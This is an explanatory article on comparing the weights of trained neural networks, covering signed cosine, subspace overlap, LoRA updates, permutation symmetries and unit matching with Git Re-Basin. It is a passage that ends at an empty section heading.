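# Comparing the weights of trained neural networks to find shared and separate subtask circuitry

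## What would it mean for two subtasks to share circuitry?

An artificial neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets. A large language model has billions of weights, and the same model can write a poem, correct a comma or add 44 to 22. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, want to know whether two such abilities depend on the same weights or on different ones.

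One way to find out whether two subtasks share circuitry is to compare weights directly. *Visualizing Weights* (2021) likens weights to the compiled instructions of a computer program, and on that view everything the network does must be encoded in them. But two programs can do the same thing with different instructions, and one instruction can serve many purposes, so the answer depends heavily on what one compares and what counts as a shared part.

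### Weights, training and fine-tuning

Most networks consist of layers. A layer multiplies a list of numbers *x* by a weight matrix *W*, then applies a simple nonlinear function σ to each entry of the result, for instance one that turns negative numbers into zero. The layer's output is *h* = σ(*Wx*). Each entry of *h* is the activation of one unit, or neuron, and the corresponding row of *W* holds that unit's incoming weights.

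Training from scratch starts with random weights. The training program repeatedly runs the network on examples, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. Two runs with different random starts usually end in different weights, even when the two networks give the same answers.

Fine-tuning takes a pretrained network with weights *W*₀ and trains it further on examples of a particular task. The resulting weights are *W*₀ + Δ*W*, where Δ*W*, the weight update, is the change made by fine-tuning.

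The update for a large matrix is as large as the matrix, so it takes a lot of storage. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced low-rank adaptation, a popular way to reduce this storage. It freezes *W*₀ and constrains the update to be a product of two thin matrices, Δ*W* = *BA*. If *W*₀ is *d* × *k*, then *B* is *d* × *r* and *A* is *r* × *k*, with *r* much smaller than *d* or *k*. The update then has rank at most *r*, so it depends on only *r* directions in the layer's input and changes only *r* directions in its output. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in the language model GPT-3, a rank-two update contains about 49,000 numbers, compared with about 151 million for a full update.

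A LoRA module is a pair of matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product *BA* is added to the base model's weights *W*₀. A user can switch tasks by subtracting one module's product and adding another's, so the modules are separate in storage. But when the network runs, it adds *W*₀*x* and *BAx*, so two modules that share no parameters may still rely on the same circuitry in the base model.

### A network that adds or multiplies

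A network might receive pictures of two handwritten digits and a signal for "add" or "multiply", and have to output the digits' sum or product. The subtasks are the parts of this task that we can specify on their own: reading the left digit, reading the right digit, adding, and multiplying.

A circuit is the parts of the network that carry out one such computation. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it as a set of features (directions in the activations of a layer, often single neurons) and the weighted connections between them. A module is defined more strictly, as a group of parts that does one job and depends little on the rest of the network. If the circuit for adding runs through units that also serve ten other circuits, it is not a module.

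If adding and multiplying were fully separate in this network, it would contain two complete circuits, each with its own digit readers, and the signal would only select which circuit's answer to output. Deleting the addition circuit would not affect multiplication. With partial sharing, one pair of digit readers would feed both an adder and a multiplier, which is how an engineer would probably build it. With full sharing, multiplication would also need every weight that addition needs. The signal would change the activations so that the same weights produced a sum in one case and a product in the other.

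Partial sharing can also occur between operations that seem to need different circuits. Multiplying two positive numbers is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a network could use one adder for both addition and multiplication, with no separate multiplier, and change only how it encodes the digits and decodes the result.

*Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) trained a similar network to add or multiply two-digit numbers modulo 100, with the digits given as codes instead of pictures. The two operations used partly the same weights, sharing more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers between them. Multiplication needed 3.8 times as many weights as addition. The sharing in the input and output layers may come from the mechanism that switches between operations.

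Csordás and colleagues also distinguish specialisation from reuse. A network specialises if it uses different modules for different functions, such as adding and multiplying. It reuses a module if it applies that module wherever the same function is needed, such as reading the left digit and reading the right. In an ordinary fully connected layer, the images of the two digits enter at different inputs and pass through different weights, so the two digit readers cannot share any weights in that layer, even though they do the same job.

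Whether two subtasks share circuitry also depends on what counts as a part. Csordás and colleagues point out that two computations can share a unit while sharing none of the weights that feed it, and they think of units as little more than wires. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares larger parts called attention heads, which move information from one word to another in a language model. One task was to work out which of two named people receives a gift, and the other was to recall the colour of an object from a list. In GPT-2 Medium, 25 of 32 important heads (78%) served both tasks, and most of the difference between the tasks came from one small group of heads replacing another. The percentage depends on the cut-off for importance, which was the top 2% of heads for each task. Because it counts whole heads, it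 doesn't show whether the two tasks use the same weights within a head.

### Three things one can compare

Suppose someone trains one network to add and another to multiply, each from its own random start. The networks have separate weights, so they cannot literally share circuitry. If their weights nevertheless match, the reason may be that the two subtasks call for the same design and training found it twice. That inference relies on something like what Olah and colleagues call universality, the claim that analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. They found neurons that detect curves in every non-trivial vision model they examined carefully, which is some evidence for universality, but they labelled the claim speculative. A mismatch is weaker evidence than a match, because the order of the hidden units is arbitrary, and reordering them changes the weight matrices without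 changing what the network computes.

Fine-tuning removes much of that arbitrariness. One could start from a base model that already reads digits, fine-tune one copy to add and another to multiply, and compare the two weight updates. Similar changes to the same matrices would suggest that the two subtasks use the same parts of the base model. But an update shows what fine-tuning changed, which may differ from what the network uses. For example, both copies could depend on the base model's digit-reading circuitry even if neither update changed it, because it already worked well enough.

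The comparison closest to the literal question trains a single network on both operations, then looks for the weights each operation needs. This typically means searching, for each operation, for a mask that keeps some weights and sets the rest to zero. Weights that both masks keep are candidates for shared circuitry, while weights that only one mask keeps appear to be dedicated to that operation. Of the three comparisons, this one invites the strongest inference, but a weight that both operations need could still play a different role in each.

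### How weights connect and what breaks

The question of shared circuitry involves two kinds of modularity, structural and functional. A network is structurally modular if its weights connect units densely within groups and sparsely between them. Functional modularity concerns what each group does, and in particular what the network can no longer do when that group is removed. It would be convenient if we could infer functional modularity from structural modularity.

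Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this on a two-digit task. They built a network from two densely connected halves of 100 neurons each, with a controllable number of connections between the halves. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to return one digit if both were odd or both even, and the other digit otherwise. Each half needs to pass on only a single bit to do this, so one might expect each to specialise in its own digit as soon as the connections between the halves became somewhat sparse.

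Béna and Goodman measured structural modularity with a standard score, Q, which runs from 0 to 0.5 for a network with two equal halves. On two of their three measures of function, specialisation began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where the network has fewer than 100 of the 10,000 possible connections in each direction between the halves. At Q = 0.35, which most people would call clearly modular, there was little or no specialisation on any measure. These are tiny networks on a toy task, but they are enough to show that modular structure does not guarantee specialised function.

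Callum McDougall, Lucius Bushnaq and Avery ran into the same problem while studying what makes networks modular, a project described in the forum series *Selection Theorems* (McDougall, 2022). They started from Kashtan and Alon's 2005 claim that networks become modular if the goal keeps alternating between tasks with common subtasks, but they mostly failed to replicate the neural-network version.

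They then published ten proposed experiments for others to run. In one, a network receives two handwritten digits and must output their sum, and later *a* times one digit plus *b* times the other, with *a* and *b* changing every so often during training. Recognizing the digits stays useful while the arithmetic keeps changing, so a modular solution should help. Another makes the subtasks serial, so that the first image determines what to look for in the second.

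The main difficulty was measuring modularity. A score based on the size of the weights and one based on derivatives (how strongly one unit responds to changes in another) seemed to give such different results that one could show significant modularity in a network where the other showed none. The group suspected that connection strength is a poor measure of communication, since two strong connections can cancel each other out.

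The usual functional test is ablation, which means removing or neutralising part of the network and checking which abilities suffer. Experimenters can set activations to zero, replace them with their average, or swap in the values they take on a different input. A single ablation is weak evidence, because if removing some units ruins addition but spares multiplication, addition may just be more fragile. Neuroscientists therefore look for a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs only the first ability and damage to another part impairs only the second.

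In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) ran ablations of this kind across 46 tasks in six language models. For each task, they neutralised the most important 0.1% of neurons and measured accuracy on the other tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on tasks in the same domain, such as formal or physical reasoning, and 2.5% on tasks in other domains. The gap varied by domain. Neutralising the neurons for language tasks lowered accuracy by 20.4% on other language tasks and by less than 0.5% on tasks in other domains, whereas for social reasoning the drops were 7.9% and 2.0%.

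Two functions may still be separable when ablating neurons shows no double dissociation, because the separation can lie along directions in activation space that each combine many neurons. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) trained small networks on 11 cognitive tasks and picked two tasks with no computation in common. In one type of network, removing neurons gave a double-dissociation score of 0.00. When they rotated the activation space and removed sets of directions instead, the score rose to 0.37. A more flexible transformation gave 0.47.

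### Why people want to know

Merullo and colleagues describe the worst case for understanding a network piece by piece, in which every task has its own unique circuit and a complete list of circuits is no more useful than the network itself. The list would be shorter if different tasks' circuits shared parts.

Whether subtasks share weights also matters in practice to anyone who retrains a network or tries to delete an ability from it. Changing how a network adds won't affect how it multiplies if the two subtasks use disjoint weights, but a careless edit damages both if they share the weights that read digits. But sharing helps during training. Csordás and colleagues give the example of a network that must compute both *a* × *b* and (*c* + *d*) × *e*. A single multiplier would learn from both expressions, and so would handle a wider range of numbers than if it learned from only one.

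Shared circuitry may also predict where an ability will carry over. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models the same sums in numerals and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% in numerals, 36.4% in English words and 6.8% in Italian. Models whose circuit for English sums overlapped more with their circuit for numerals did better in English (a correlation of 0.75), but the trend for Italian was not statistically significant. A model almost always gets the answer wrong when it does not engage its numeral circuit, but it may still fail when it does. De Varda and colleagues acknowledge that they can identify which units two formats share without knowing what those units compute.

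Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) studied three Llama models in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* and found a compact set of neurons that served arithmetic in symbols, Python code and word problems. When a model solved a problem in one format but failed it in another, they copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This repaired more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. The models had the neurons they needed in the failing format too, but those neurons had the wrong activations.

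## How is the similarity of two sets of weights calculated?

Fine-tuning one copy of a base model to add and another to multiply gives two updates for every weight matrix, Δ₁ and Δ₂. Each has *m* rows and *n* columns, because the matrix turns *n* input numbers into *m* output numbers. Researchers mostly compare such updates in two ways. The signed cosine measures whether the updates changed the same weights in the same direction. Subspace overlap measures whether they respond to the same inputs or affect the same outputs, and it can be high even when the cosine is zero.

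### The signed cosine

To calculate the signed cosine, write each update out as one long vector of *mn* numbers. Multiply the two vectors entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the lengths of both vectors:

signed cosine = ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ / (‖Δ₁‖ ‖Δ₂‖)

Here ⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖Δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The cosine is 1 if one update is a positive multiple of the other, −1 if it is a negative multiple, and 0 if the positive and negative products cancel out. Doubling an update doesn't change the cosine.

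Cosine similarity gives very different information when applied to the full weights rather than the updates. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, compared the full weights of seven released base models with those of their instruction-following versions, and every cosine was at least 0.99. These values mostly reflect the weights that both models in each pair started from, so they reveal very little about what fine-tuning did. They are still a good test of whether two models share a starting point. One released fine-tune of OLMo 2 1B had a cosine of 0.00 with the published base model, so it must have started from other weights.

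### Input directions and output directions

The cosine treats a matrix as a list of numbers and ignores the fact that it turns inputs into outputs. The singular value decomposition makes this structure visible. It writes any matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + σ₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each *v*ᵢ (a right singular vector) is a direction in the layer's input, each *u*ᵢ (a left singular vector) is a direction in its output, and each σᵢ (a singular value) is a strength. For an input *x*, the piece σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ multiplies the amount of *x* that lies along *v*ᵢ by σᵢ and adds that much of *u*ᵢ to the output. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, as are the output directions, and the pieces are ordered from strongest to weakest.

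This decomposition picks up differences that statistics of individual weights miss. *Joint Null-Space Projection for Data-Free Model Merging* (Xia, 2026) gives the example of shuffling an update's columns, which keeps the same numbers but changes which inputs the matrix responds to.

The squared strengths add up to the sum of the update's squared entries, which researchers call its energy. Researchers usually compare only the strongest directions because the first *k* pieces together form the closest possible approximation of rank *k*. But that approximation can leave out much of the energy. When Altaf fine-tuned a language model with half a billion parameters to follow instructions, the strongest direction held 4.2% of a matrix's update energy on average. Reaching 90% took about 54% of the available directions.

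### Subspace overlap

Take the *k* strongest output directions of Δ₁ and set them side by side as the columns of a matrix *U*₁, which has *m* rows and *k* columns. Build *U*₂ from Δ₂ in the same way. The product *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂ is a *k* × *k* table, and its entry in row *i* and column *j* is the cosine between the *i*-th direction of the first update and the *j*-th direction of the second. Square every entry, add up the squares, and divide by *k*:

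output overlap = ‖*U*₁ᵀ*U*₂‖² / *k*

The overlap is 1 when the two sets of directions span the same subspace, and 0 when every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other. Input overlap is calculated the same way, using the right singular vectors.

The sum has to run over all pairs because many different sets of vectors can describe the same subspace. For example, two arrows at right angles on a tabletop still describe its surface if you rotate them both by 30 degrees. The rotation changes the individual entries of *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂ but not the sum of their squares.

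For example, if *k* = 2 and the table has 0.8 and 0.6 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, the squares are 0.64 and 0.36. They add up to 1, so the overlap is 0.5.

The numbers 0.8 and 0.6 are also the cosines of the principal angles between the two subspaces, here about 37 and 53 degrees. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between a unit vector in one subspace and a unit vector in the other. Each later angle is found the same way among vectors at right angles to those already picked, until each subspace has supplied *k* vectors.

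*JIVEAdapter* (2026), a paper on adapting one model to many tasks, includes a short proof that the singular values of *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂ are the cosines of the principal angles, a result it credits to Björck and Golub (1973). Any unit vector in the first subspace can be written as *U*₁*a*, and any unit vector in the second as *U*₂*b*, where *a* and *b* are unit vectors. The cosine of the angle between them is *a*ᵀ(*U*₁ᵀ*U*₂)*b*. Its largest possible value is the largest singular value of *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂, which is therefore the cosine of the first principal angle. The later angles follow in the same way. Since the squared entries of any matrix have the same sum as its squared singular values, subspace overlap is the mean squared cosine of the principal angles.

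An average can hide the pattern of the angles. An overlap of 0.5 at *k* = 2 could mean that the updates have two moderately similar directions, as in the example, or that they share one direction exactly and the other has no counterpart. These are quite different findings about shared and separate circuitry. Some papers report the mean angle instead, as *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) does for training gradients, but the mean angle is 45 degrees in both cases. Listing all *k* angles would distinguish them.

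### Chance levels

Two random subspaces overlap a little. To work out how much, we can take one fixed unit vector and one random unit vector in *m* dimensions. If we choose axes so that the fixed vector lies along one of them, the squared cosine between the two vectors is the square of the random vector's coordinate on that axis. The random vector's *m* squared coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same expected value, so the expected squared cosine is 1/*m*.

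The table *U*₁ᵀ*U*₂ contains *k*² such cosines. Their squares add up to *k*²/*m* on average, and dividing by *k* gives

chance level = *k*/*m*

With 16 directions in 896 dimensions, this comes to 16/896, or 0.018.

If the subspaces have different sizes, *k*₁ and *k*₂, the expected sum of squares is *k*₁*k*₂/*m*. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) divides the sum by the smaller size, so the overlap is 1 when the smaller subspace lies entirely inside the larger one. The chance level is then max(*k*₁, *k*₂)/*m*. In 896 dimensions, comparing 16 directions with 160 gives 0.18 by chance, ten times as much as comparing 16 with 16.

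For the signed cosine, the two long vectors have *mn* dimensions, so the expected squared cosine of two random updates is 1/(*mn*). The cosine averages zero because positive and negative values are equally likely, and its typical size is 1/√(*mn*), or about 0.001 for an 896 × 896 matrix.

Two LoRA updates can have a cosine near zero and still have something in common. *Mostly Reading* (Pulici, Chu and colleagues, 2026) shows why. Suppose two LoRA modules receive the same gradient *G*, which determines how training would change the full matrix. Each module has its own random *A*, which stays close to its starting value. Under plain gradient steps, *B* grows in proportion to *GA*ᵀ, so the update *BA* is proportional to *GA*ᵀ*A*. The factor *A*ᵀ*A* acts roughly like a filter that lets through only *r* random directions out of the *n* input directions.

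Each update therefore keeps about *r*/*n* of the energy of *G*. The two updates can overlap only in what passes both filters, which is about (*r*/*n*)² of the energy of *G*. Dividing the second fraction by the first gives a cosine of about *r*/*n*, or 0.002 for rank 8 and 4,096 inputs. So two modules could learn from the same signal and still look almost unrelated.

Random matrices are a low bar for real fine-tunes, and the next section but one considers harder ones.

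### What each measure ignores

Let *u*, *v* and *w* be unit vectors, with *v* and *w* at right angles. Suppose the input moves along *v* when the left digit is a seven and along *w* when the right digit is a seven. The update *uv*ᵀ adds *u* to the output for a seven on the left, and *uw*ᵀ adds the same *u* for a seven on the right. The inner product of the two updates is (*u*·*u*)(*v*·*w*) = 0, so their signed cosine is 0. Their output overlap is 1 because both updates change the output along *u*, but their input overlap is 0 because *v* and *w* are at right angles.

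The updates *uv*ᵀ and −*uv*ᵀ have opposite effects on the network. Their cosine is −1, but both overlaps are 1, since *u* and −*u* lie on the same line. The table adds two more pairs, which use a second output direction *t* perpendicular to *u*.

| First update | Second update | *k* | Signed cosine | Output overlap | Input overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *uv*ᵀ | *uw*ᵀ | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| *uv*ᵀ | −*uv*ᵀ | 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
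| *uv*ᵀ + *tw*ᵀ | *uw*ᵀ + *tv*ᵀ | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10*uv*ᵀ + *tw*ᵀ | *uv*ᵀ + 10*tw*ᵀ | 2 | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

The updates in the third row use the same inputs and outputs but connect them the other way round. Those in the fourth row connect them in the same way but with very different strengths. In both rows, subspace overlap is 1 for both the inputs and the outputs.

One formula explains all four rows. If the second update has strengths τⱼ, output directions *p*ⱼ and input directions *q*ⱼ, then

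⟨Δ₁, Δ₂⟩ = Σᵢⱼ σᵢτⱼ (*u*ᵢ·*p*ⱼ)(*v*ᵢ·*q*ⱼ)

A pair of pieces contributes to the cosine only if both their output directions and their input directions line up. Output overlap uses only the square of the first bracket, for the top *k* directions. Squaring removes the sign, leaving out σᵢ and τⱼ removes the strengths, and leaving out the second bracket removes the pairing of inputs with outputs.

The cosine keeps all of that except the overall size of each update. But it is near zero both for the first row, where the updates share their output direction, and for a pair that shares nothing, so it can't be used to tell them apart. Altaf found cosines below 0.01 between fine-tunes on unrelated data, even though their output subspaces overlapped by 0.10 to 0.22.

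So a high overlap is weaker evidence of a common function than it sounds. *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs* (2025) describes LoRA modules as functionally aligned if their subspaces align, which the second row of the table contradicts. But the paper also points out that *BA* equals (*BR*)(*R*⁻¹*A*) for any invertible matrix *R*, so many different pairs of thin matrices produce the same update. For example, flipping the sign of both *A* and *B* changes nothing in the network, yet the cosine between the old *A* and the new one is −1. Calculating the signed cosine of two LoRA modules therefore requires multiplying out *BA* for each module first.

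Xia uses overlap to merge several fine-tuned models into one. Xia assumes that two tasks conflict if they use the same direction, so the method removes from each update whatever lies in the strongest input directions of the other updates. Xia acknowledges that overlap alone doesn't establish a conflict, because both tasks might benefit from the same change.

### Projection energy

Overlap gives each of the *k* directions an equal vote. Projection energy instead measures what share of one whole update lies in another's subspace. With *U*₁ built as before, it is

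projection energy = ‖*U*₁*U*₁ᵀΔ₂‖² / ‖Δ₂‖²

The matrix *U*₁*U*₁ᵀ keeps only the part of each output that lies in the first update's subspace. Strong directions of Δ₂ count for more than weak ones, and only the first update needs a cut-off *k*. The chance level is again *k*/*m*, because a random subspace captures that share of any vector on average.

The order of the two updates matters. If Δ₁ = *uv*ᵀ and Δ₂ = *uv*ᵀ + *tw*ᵀ, half the energy of Δ₂ lies in the output subspace of Δ₁, but all the energy of Δ₁ lies in the output subspace of Δ₂. This asymmetry is useful when one update may contain another, for instance when a model learns addition in one fine-tuning run and both addition and multiplication in a second.

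*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) links the persona a model adopts to a subspace of eight directions in a 5,120-dimensional output space. A fine-tune on narrow data put 17.1% of its update energy in that subspace, about a hundred times the 0.16% expected by chance.

Energy measures the size of a change, which can differ from its effect. Ponkshe and colleagues took the alignment update, the change that turns a base model into a well-behaved assistant. They then fine-tuned the assistant on maths problems and projected this second update onto the strongest directions of the first. The projection kept no more energy than a projection onto random directions, but it consistently preserved more of the improvement in maths.

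### Choices that change the result

The measured similarity can depend entirely on the number of directions compared, *k*. In the fourth row of the table above, both overlaps are 1 at *k* = 2 but 0 at *k* = 1, because the stronger piece of one update is the weaker piece of the other.

A larger *k* also raises the overlap expected by chance. *Reuse or Relearn?* (2026), a study of models for satellite data, uses *k* = 32. One of its models, Presto, has matrices only 128 wide, so 32 directions cover a quarter of the space and two random subspaces would overlap by 0.25. The paper uses this to explain why Presto doesn't follow the pattern of the other models.

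Instead of fixing *k*, Ponkshe and colleagues keep enough directions to hold a chosen share of the energy. This adapts *k* to each update, but *k* gets large when there is a long tail of weak directions. If 90% of the energy takes 54% of the directions in a square matrix, the chance level is already 0.54. No choice of *k* guarantees keeping the directions that matter for the task, since a weak direction can still be important.

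The measured similarity also depends on whether one compares the input or the output side of the matrices. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How do World Models and Policies Compose in LLM Agents?*, trained two copies of a language model to carry out household tasks in a text-based simulation. One copy started directly from the base model, and the other had first learned to predict the results of actions. They then compared the updates that task training made in the two copies, using only the strongest direction of each matrix. The mean overlap was 0.04 on the output side and 0.63 on the input side, so a reader who saw only the first number could conclude that the updates were nearly unrelated, and one who saw only the second that they were closely related.

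Papers don't always make it clear whether they use the left or right singular vectors. For example, Ponkshe and colleagues refer to right singular vectors at one point where their formulas use the left ones.

Most papers average over many matrices, and the result can depend on how the layers are combined. Suppose two updates have a cosine of 0 in one layer, where both have size 10, and a cosine of 0.8 in another, where both have size 1. The average cosine is 0.4. Joining the layers into one vector before taking the cosine gives 0.8/101, or about 0.008. Pulici and colleagues average layer by layer and note that their result describes the typical layer, which may differ from the update as a whole.

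Averaging affects chance levels as well. The model Altaf used has seven kinds of matrix, with output widths of 128, 896 and 4,864. At *k* = 16 their chance levels are 0.125, 0.018 and 0.003, and the average over all seven kinds is 0.04. The two kinds with width 128 contribute about four-fifths of that average. On the input side, where every matrix is at least 896 wide, the same calculation gives 0.016.

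The formula for overlap also varies between papers. Pulici and colleagues take the square root of the standard overlap, so their chance level for eight directions in 4,096 dimensions is 0.044 instead of 0.002. They report an average overlap of 0.155, about three times their average chance level of 0.051. Without the square root, the ratio would be roughly nine.

### The subspace analysis in the LoRA paper

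Hu and colleagues used subspace overlap in their 2021 LoRA paper to work out why low ranks were enough. They trained LoRA modules of rank 8 and rank 64 on the same pretrained GPT-3 and extracted the input directions of each module's *A* matrix. For every *i* up to 8 and every *j* up to 64, they calculated how much of the subspace spanned by the rank-8 module's top *i* directions lay within that spanned by the rank-64 module's top *j* directions. They divided this overlap by the smaller of *i* and *j*, as Ponkshe and colleagues did later.

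The strongest direction was largely the same in both modules, with a similarity above 0.5. Two random directions in a 12,288-dimensional space would have a similarity below 0.0001 on average. The other directions mostly did not match. Hu and colleagues thought this explained why rank one performed well, and suggested that the remaining directions might contain mostly random noise from training.

Two rank-64 runs that differed only in their random seed had more directions in common in their query matrices than in their value matrices. Query matrices help determine which tokens an attention head attends to, and value matrices determine what information it moves. Pairs of random matrices had no directions in common.

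Directions that reappear when training is repeated with a new seed are probably there for a reason, but it is less safe to conclude that the others are noise. Each run starts from its own random *A*, and Pulici and colleagues argue that a module can learn something useful through whichever input directions it started with. Two runs could therefore learn the same thing in different directions.

Finally, Hu and colleagues compared an update with the base model's own weights. They projected a query matrix of GPT-3 onto the input and output directions of its rank-4 update. The projected weights had a size of 0.32, compared with 0.02 for a projection onto random directions and 61.95 for the whole matrix. So the update used directions that the base model already contained, but only weakly. The update itself had a size of 6.91, more than 20 times that of the base model's weights in those directions.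 Hu and colleagues concluded that LoRA amplifies features that pretraining had learned but not emphasised.

The finding that only a few directions recur depends on the task. *QuanTA* (2024) repeated the comparison between ranks 64 and 128 on two datasets. For RTE, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, only the strongest directions matched, much as in GPT-3. For DROP, whose reading questions often require counting or arithmetic, the similarity stayed high across many more directions.

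## When can the weights of two separately trained networks be compared?

Hu and colleagues compared LoRA runs that all modified the same pretrained GPT-3, so row 7 of a given matrix belonged to the same unit in every run. Networks trained from separate random starts don't have this correspondence between units. Their weights can look unrelated even if both networks compute exactly the same function, because the order of the hidden units and the scale of each unit's weights are arbitrary.

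### Swapping two hidden units

Consider a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output that computes

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂)

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The first hidden unit receives *x*₁ and the second receives *x*₂, so the first-layer matrix is the identity. The output weights are (1, −1). Now swap the hidden units and let each one keep its incoming and outgoing weights.

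| Network | Rows of the first-layer matrix | Output weights | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (1, −1) | ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂) |
| Swapped | (0, 1) and (1, 0) | (−1, 1) | ReLU(*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂) |
| Average of the two | (½, ½) and (½, ½) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The swap does not change the network's behaviour. But the signed cosine between the two first-layer matrices is 0, as expected for unrelated matrices, and the cosine between the output weights is −1. Averaging the two networks' weights gives a network that outputs 0 for every input, even though both original networks were correct.

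The hidden units in a network of any size can be reordered without changing its output. If *P* is a permutation matrix, which reorders the entries of a vector, this means replacing *W*₁ with *PW*₁ and *W*₂ with *W*₂*P*ᵀ. The nonlinear function acts on each unit separately, so the result is the same whether the reordering comes before or after it, and *P*ᵀ then restores the original order. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) puts the number of such reorderings at about 10³⁴⁹⁸ for a network with three hidden layers of 512 units. The random seed alone determines which of them a training run ends up with.

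### Rescaling and attention layers

ReLU units can also be rescaled. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* ReLU(*z*), so multiplying a unit's incoming weights by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten doesn't change the network's function.

Attention layers have more. An attention head decides how strongly to connect two tokens, *x* and *y*, by multiplying one by a query matrix *W*_Q and the other by a key matrix *W*_K and taking the dot product of the results:

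(*W*_Q *x*) · (*W*_K *y*) = *x*ᵀ*W*_Qᵀ*W*_K *y*

An attention head's scores depend on *W*_Q and *W*_K only through the product *W*_Qᵀ*W*_K. Multiplying *W*_Q by any invertible matrix *R*, and *W*_K by the transpose of *R*⁻¹, leaves that product unchanged but can alter every entry of both matrices. Models that encode word positions by rotating queries and keys allow fewer choices of *R*. The heads within a layer can also be reordered without changing the network's output, as hidden units can.

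*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) arranges these symmetries in a hierarchy, from reorderings up to arbitrary invertible matrices. Rotations and reflections fall in between. They are a symmetry of RMSNorm, a step in many language models that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size, because the rescaling depends only on the length of the activation vector. One can therefore rotate the whole space that connects the layers without changing the network's output, as long as one adjusts every matrix that reads from or writes to that space.

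*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) proves that if two language models always give the same outputs, then under standard assumptions an invertible matrix plus a constant shift turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. The individual coordinates of those states are still arbitrary, so they need not match between the two models.

### Which measures survive

Reordering the hidden units rearranges the entries of the first-layer matrix's output directions but leaves its strengths and input directions unchanged. If the original matrix is a sum of pieces σᵢ*u*ᵢ*v*ᵢᵀ, the reordered matrix is the sum of σᵢ(*Pu*ᵢ)*v*ᵢᵀ. The input overlap between the two matrices is therefore 1, regardless of their signed cosine and output overlap.

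In the last layer, the output directions can be compared between the two networks, but the input directions can't, because the hidden units are in a different order in each network. A middle layer has reordered units on both sides, so only its singular values can be compared, and two matrices with the same singular values may have nothing else in common.

Rescaling can make even the first layer's input overlap misleading. The function *f* above equals both 0.1 ReLU(10*x*₁) − ReLU(*x*₂) and ReLU(*x*₁) − 0.1 ReLU(10*x*₂). The strongest input direction is *x*₁ in the first version and *x*₂ in the second, so their input overlap at *k* = 1 is 0. Rescaling doesn't change the subspace spanned by all the input directions, but that subspace is uninformative if the layer uses every input.

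Rescaling is easy to undo by dividing each unit's incoming weights by their length and multiplying its outgoing weights by the same number. Undoing a reordering requires searching for which units in the two networks correspond.

### Matching the units first

Git Re-Basin searches for the reordering π of network B that brings its weights as close as possible to those of network A. If Θ lists all the weights of a network, the aim is to minimise

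‖Θ_A − π(Θ_B)‖² = ‖Θ_A‖² + ‖Θ_B‖² − 2 Θ_A · π(Θ_B)

The lengths of the two weight vectors are fixed, so this is the same as maximising their dot product. The method therefore looks for the reordering that gives the highest signed cosine between the full weights of the two networks.

The difficulty is that the order of a hidden layer affects both the matrix before it and the matrix after it, so the choices for different layers depend on one another. Ainsworth and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard for networks with more than two weight matrices. But it becomes easy if every layer except one keeps its order. Their algorithm then works as follows:

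1. Pick a hidden layer and make a table with a row for each of its units in A and a column for each of its units in B.
2. In each cell, add the dot product of the two units' incoming weights to the dot product of their outgoing weights.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, which is a standard problem with fast exact solutions.
4. Reorder B's units accordingly, move on to another layer, and repeat until nothing changes.

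In the two-unit example, the original network's first unit scores −1 with the swapped network's first unit and 2 with its second. The original network's second unit scores 2 with the swapped network's first unit and −1 with its second. Keeping the order gives a total of −2 and swapping gives 4, so the algorithm swaps the units back and recovers the original weights exactly. On real networks, the algorithm takes from seconds to a few minutes.

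Ainsworth and colleagues also tried pairing units by their activations on the same inputs. This method can match each layer separately, but it requires data. A third method adjusts the reordering to reduce the error of the averaged network. It gave the best results by a fairly small margin and required far more computation.

Matching units between two networks raises the cosine similarity expected by chance. Two random first-layer matrices with 512 units and 784 inputs typically have a cosine of about 0.002. Pairing each unit with the most similar of the 512 candidates in the other matrix raises this to roughly 0.1, even though the matrices share no function. A fair baseline therefore has to apply the same matching procedure to random networks.

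### How well matching works

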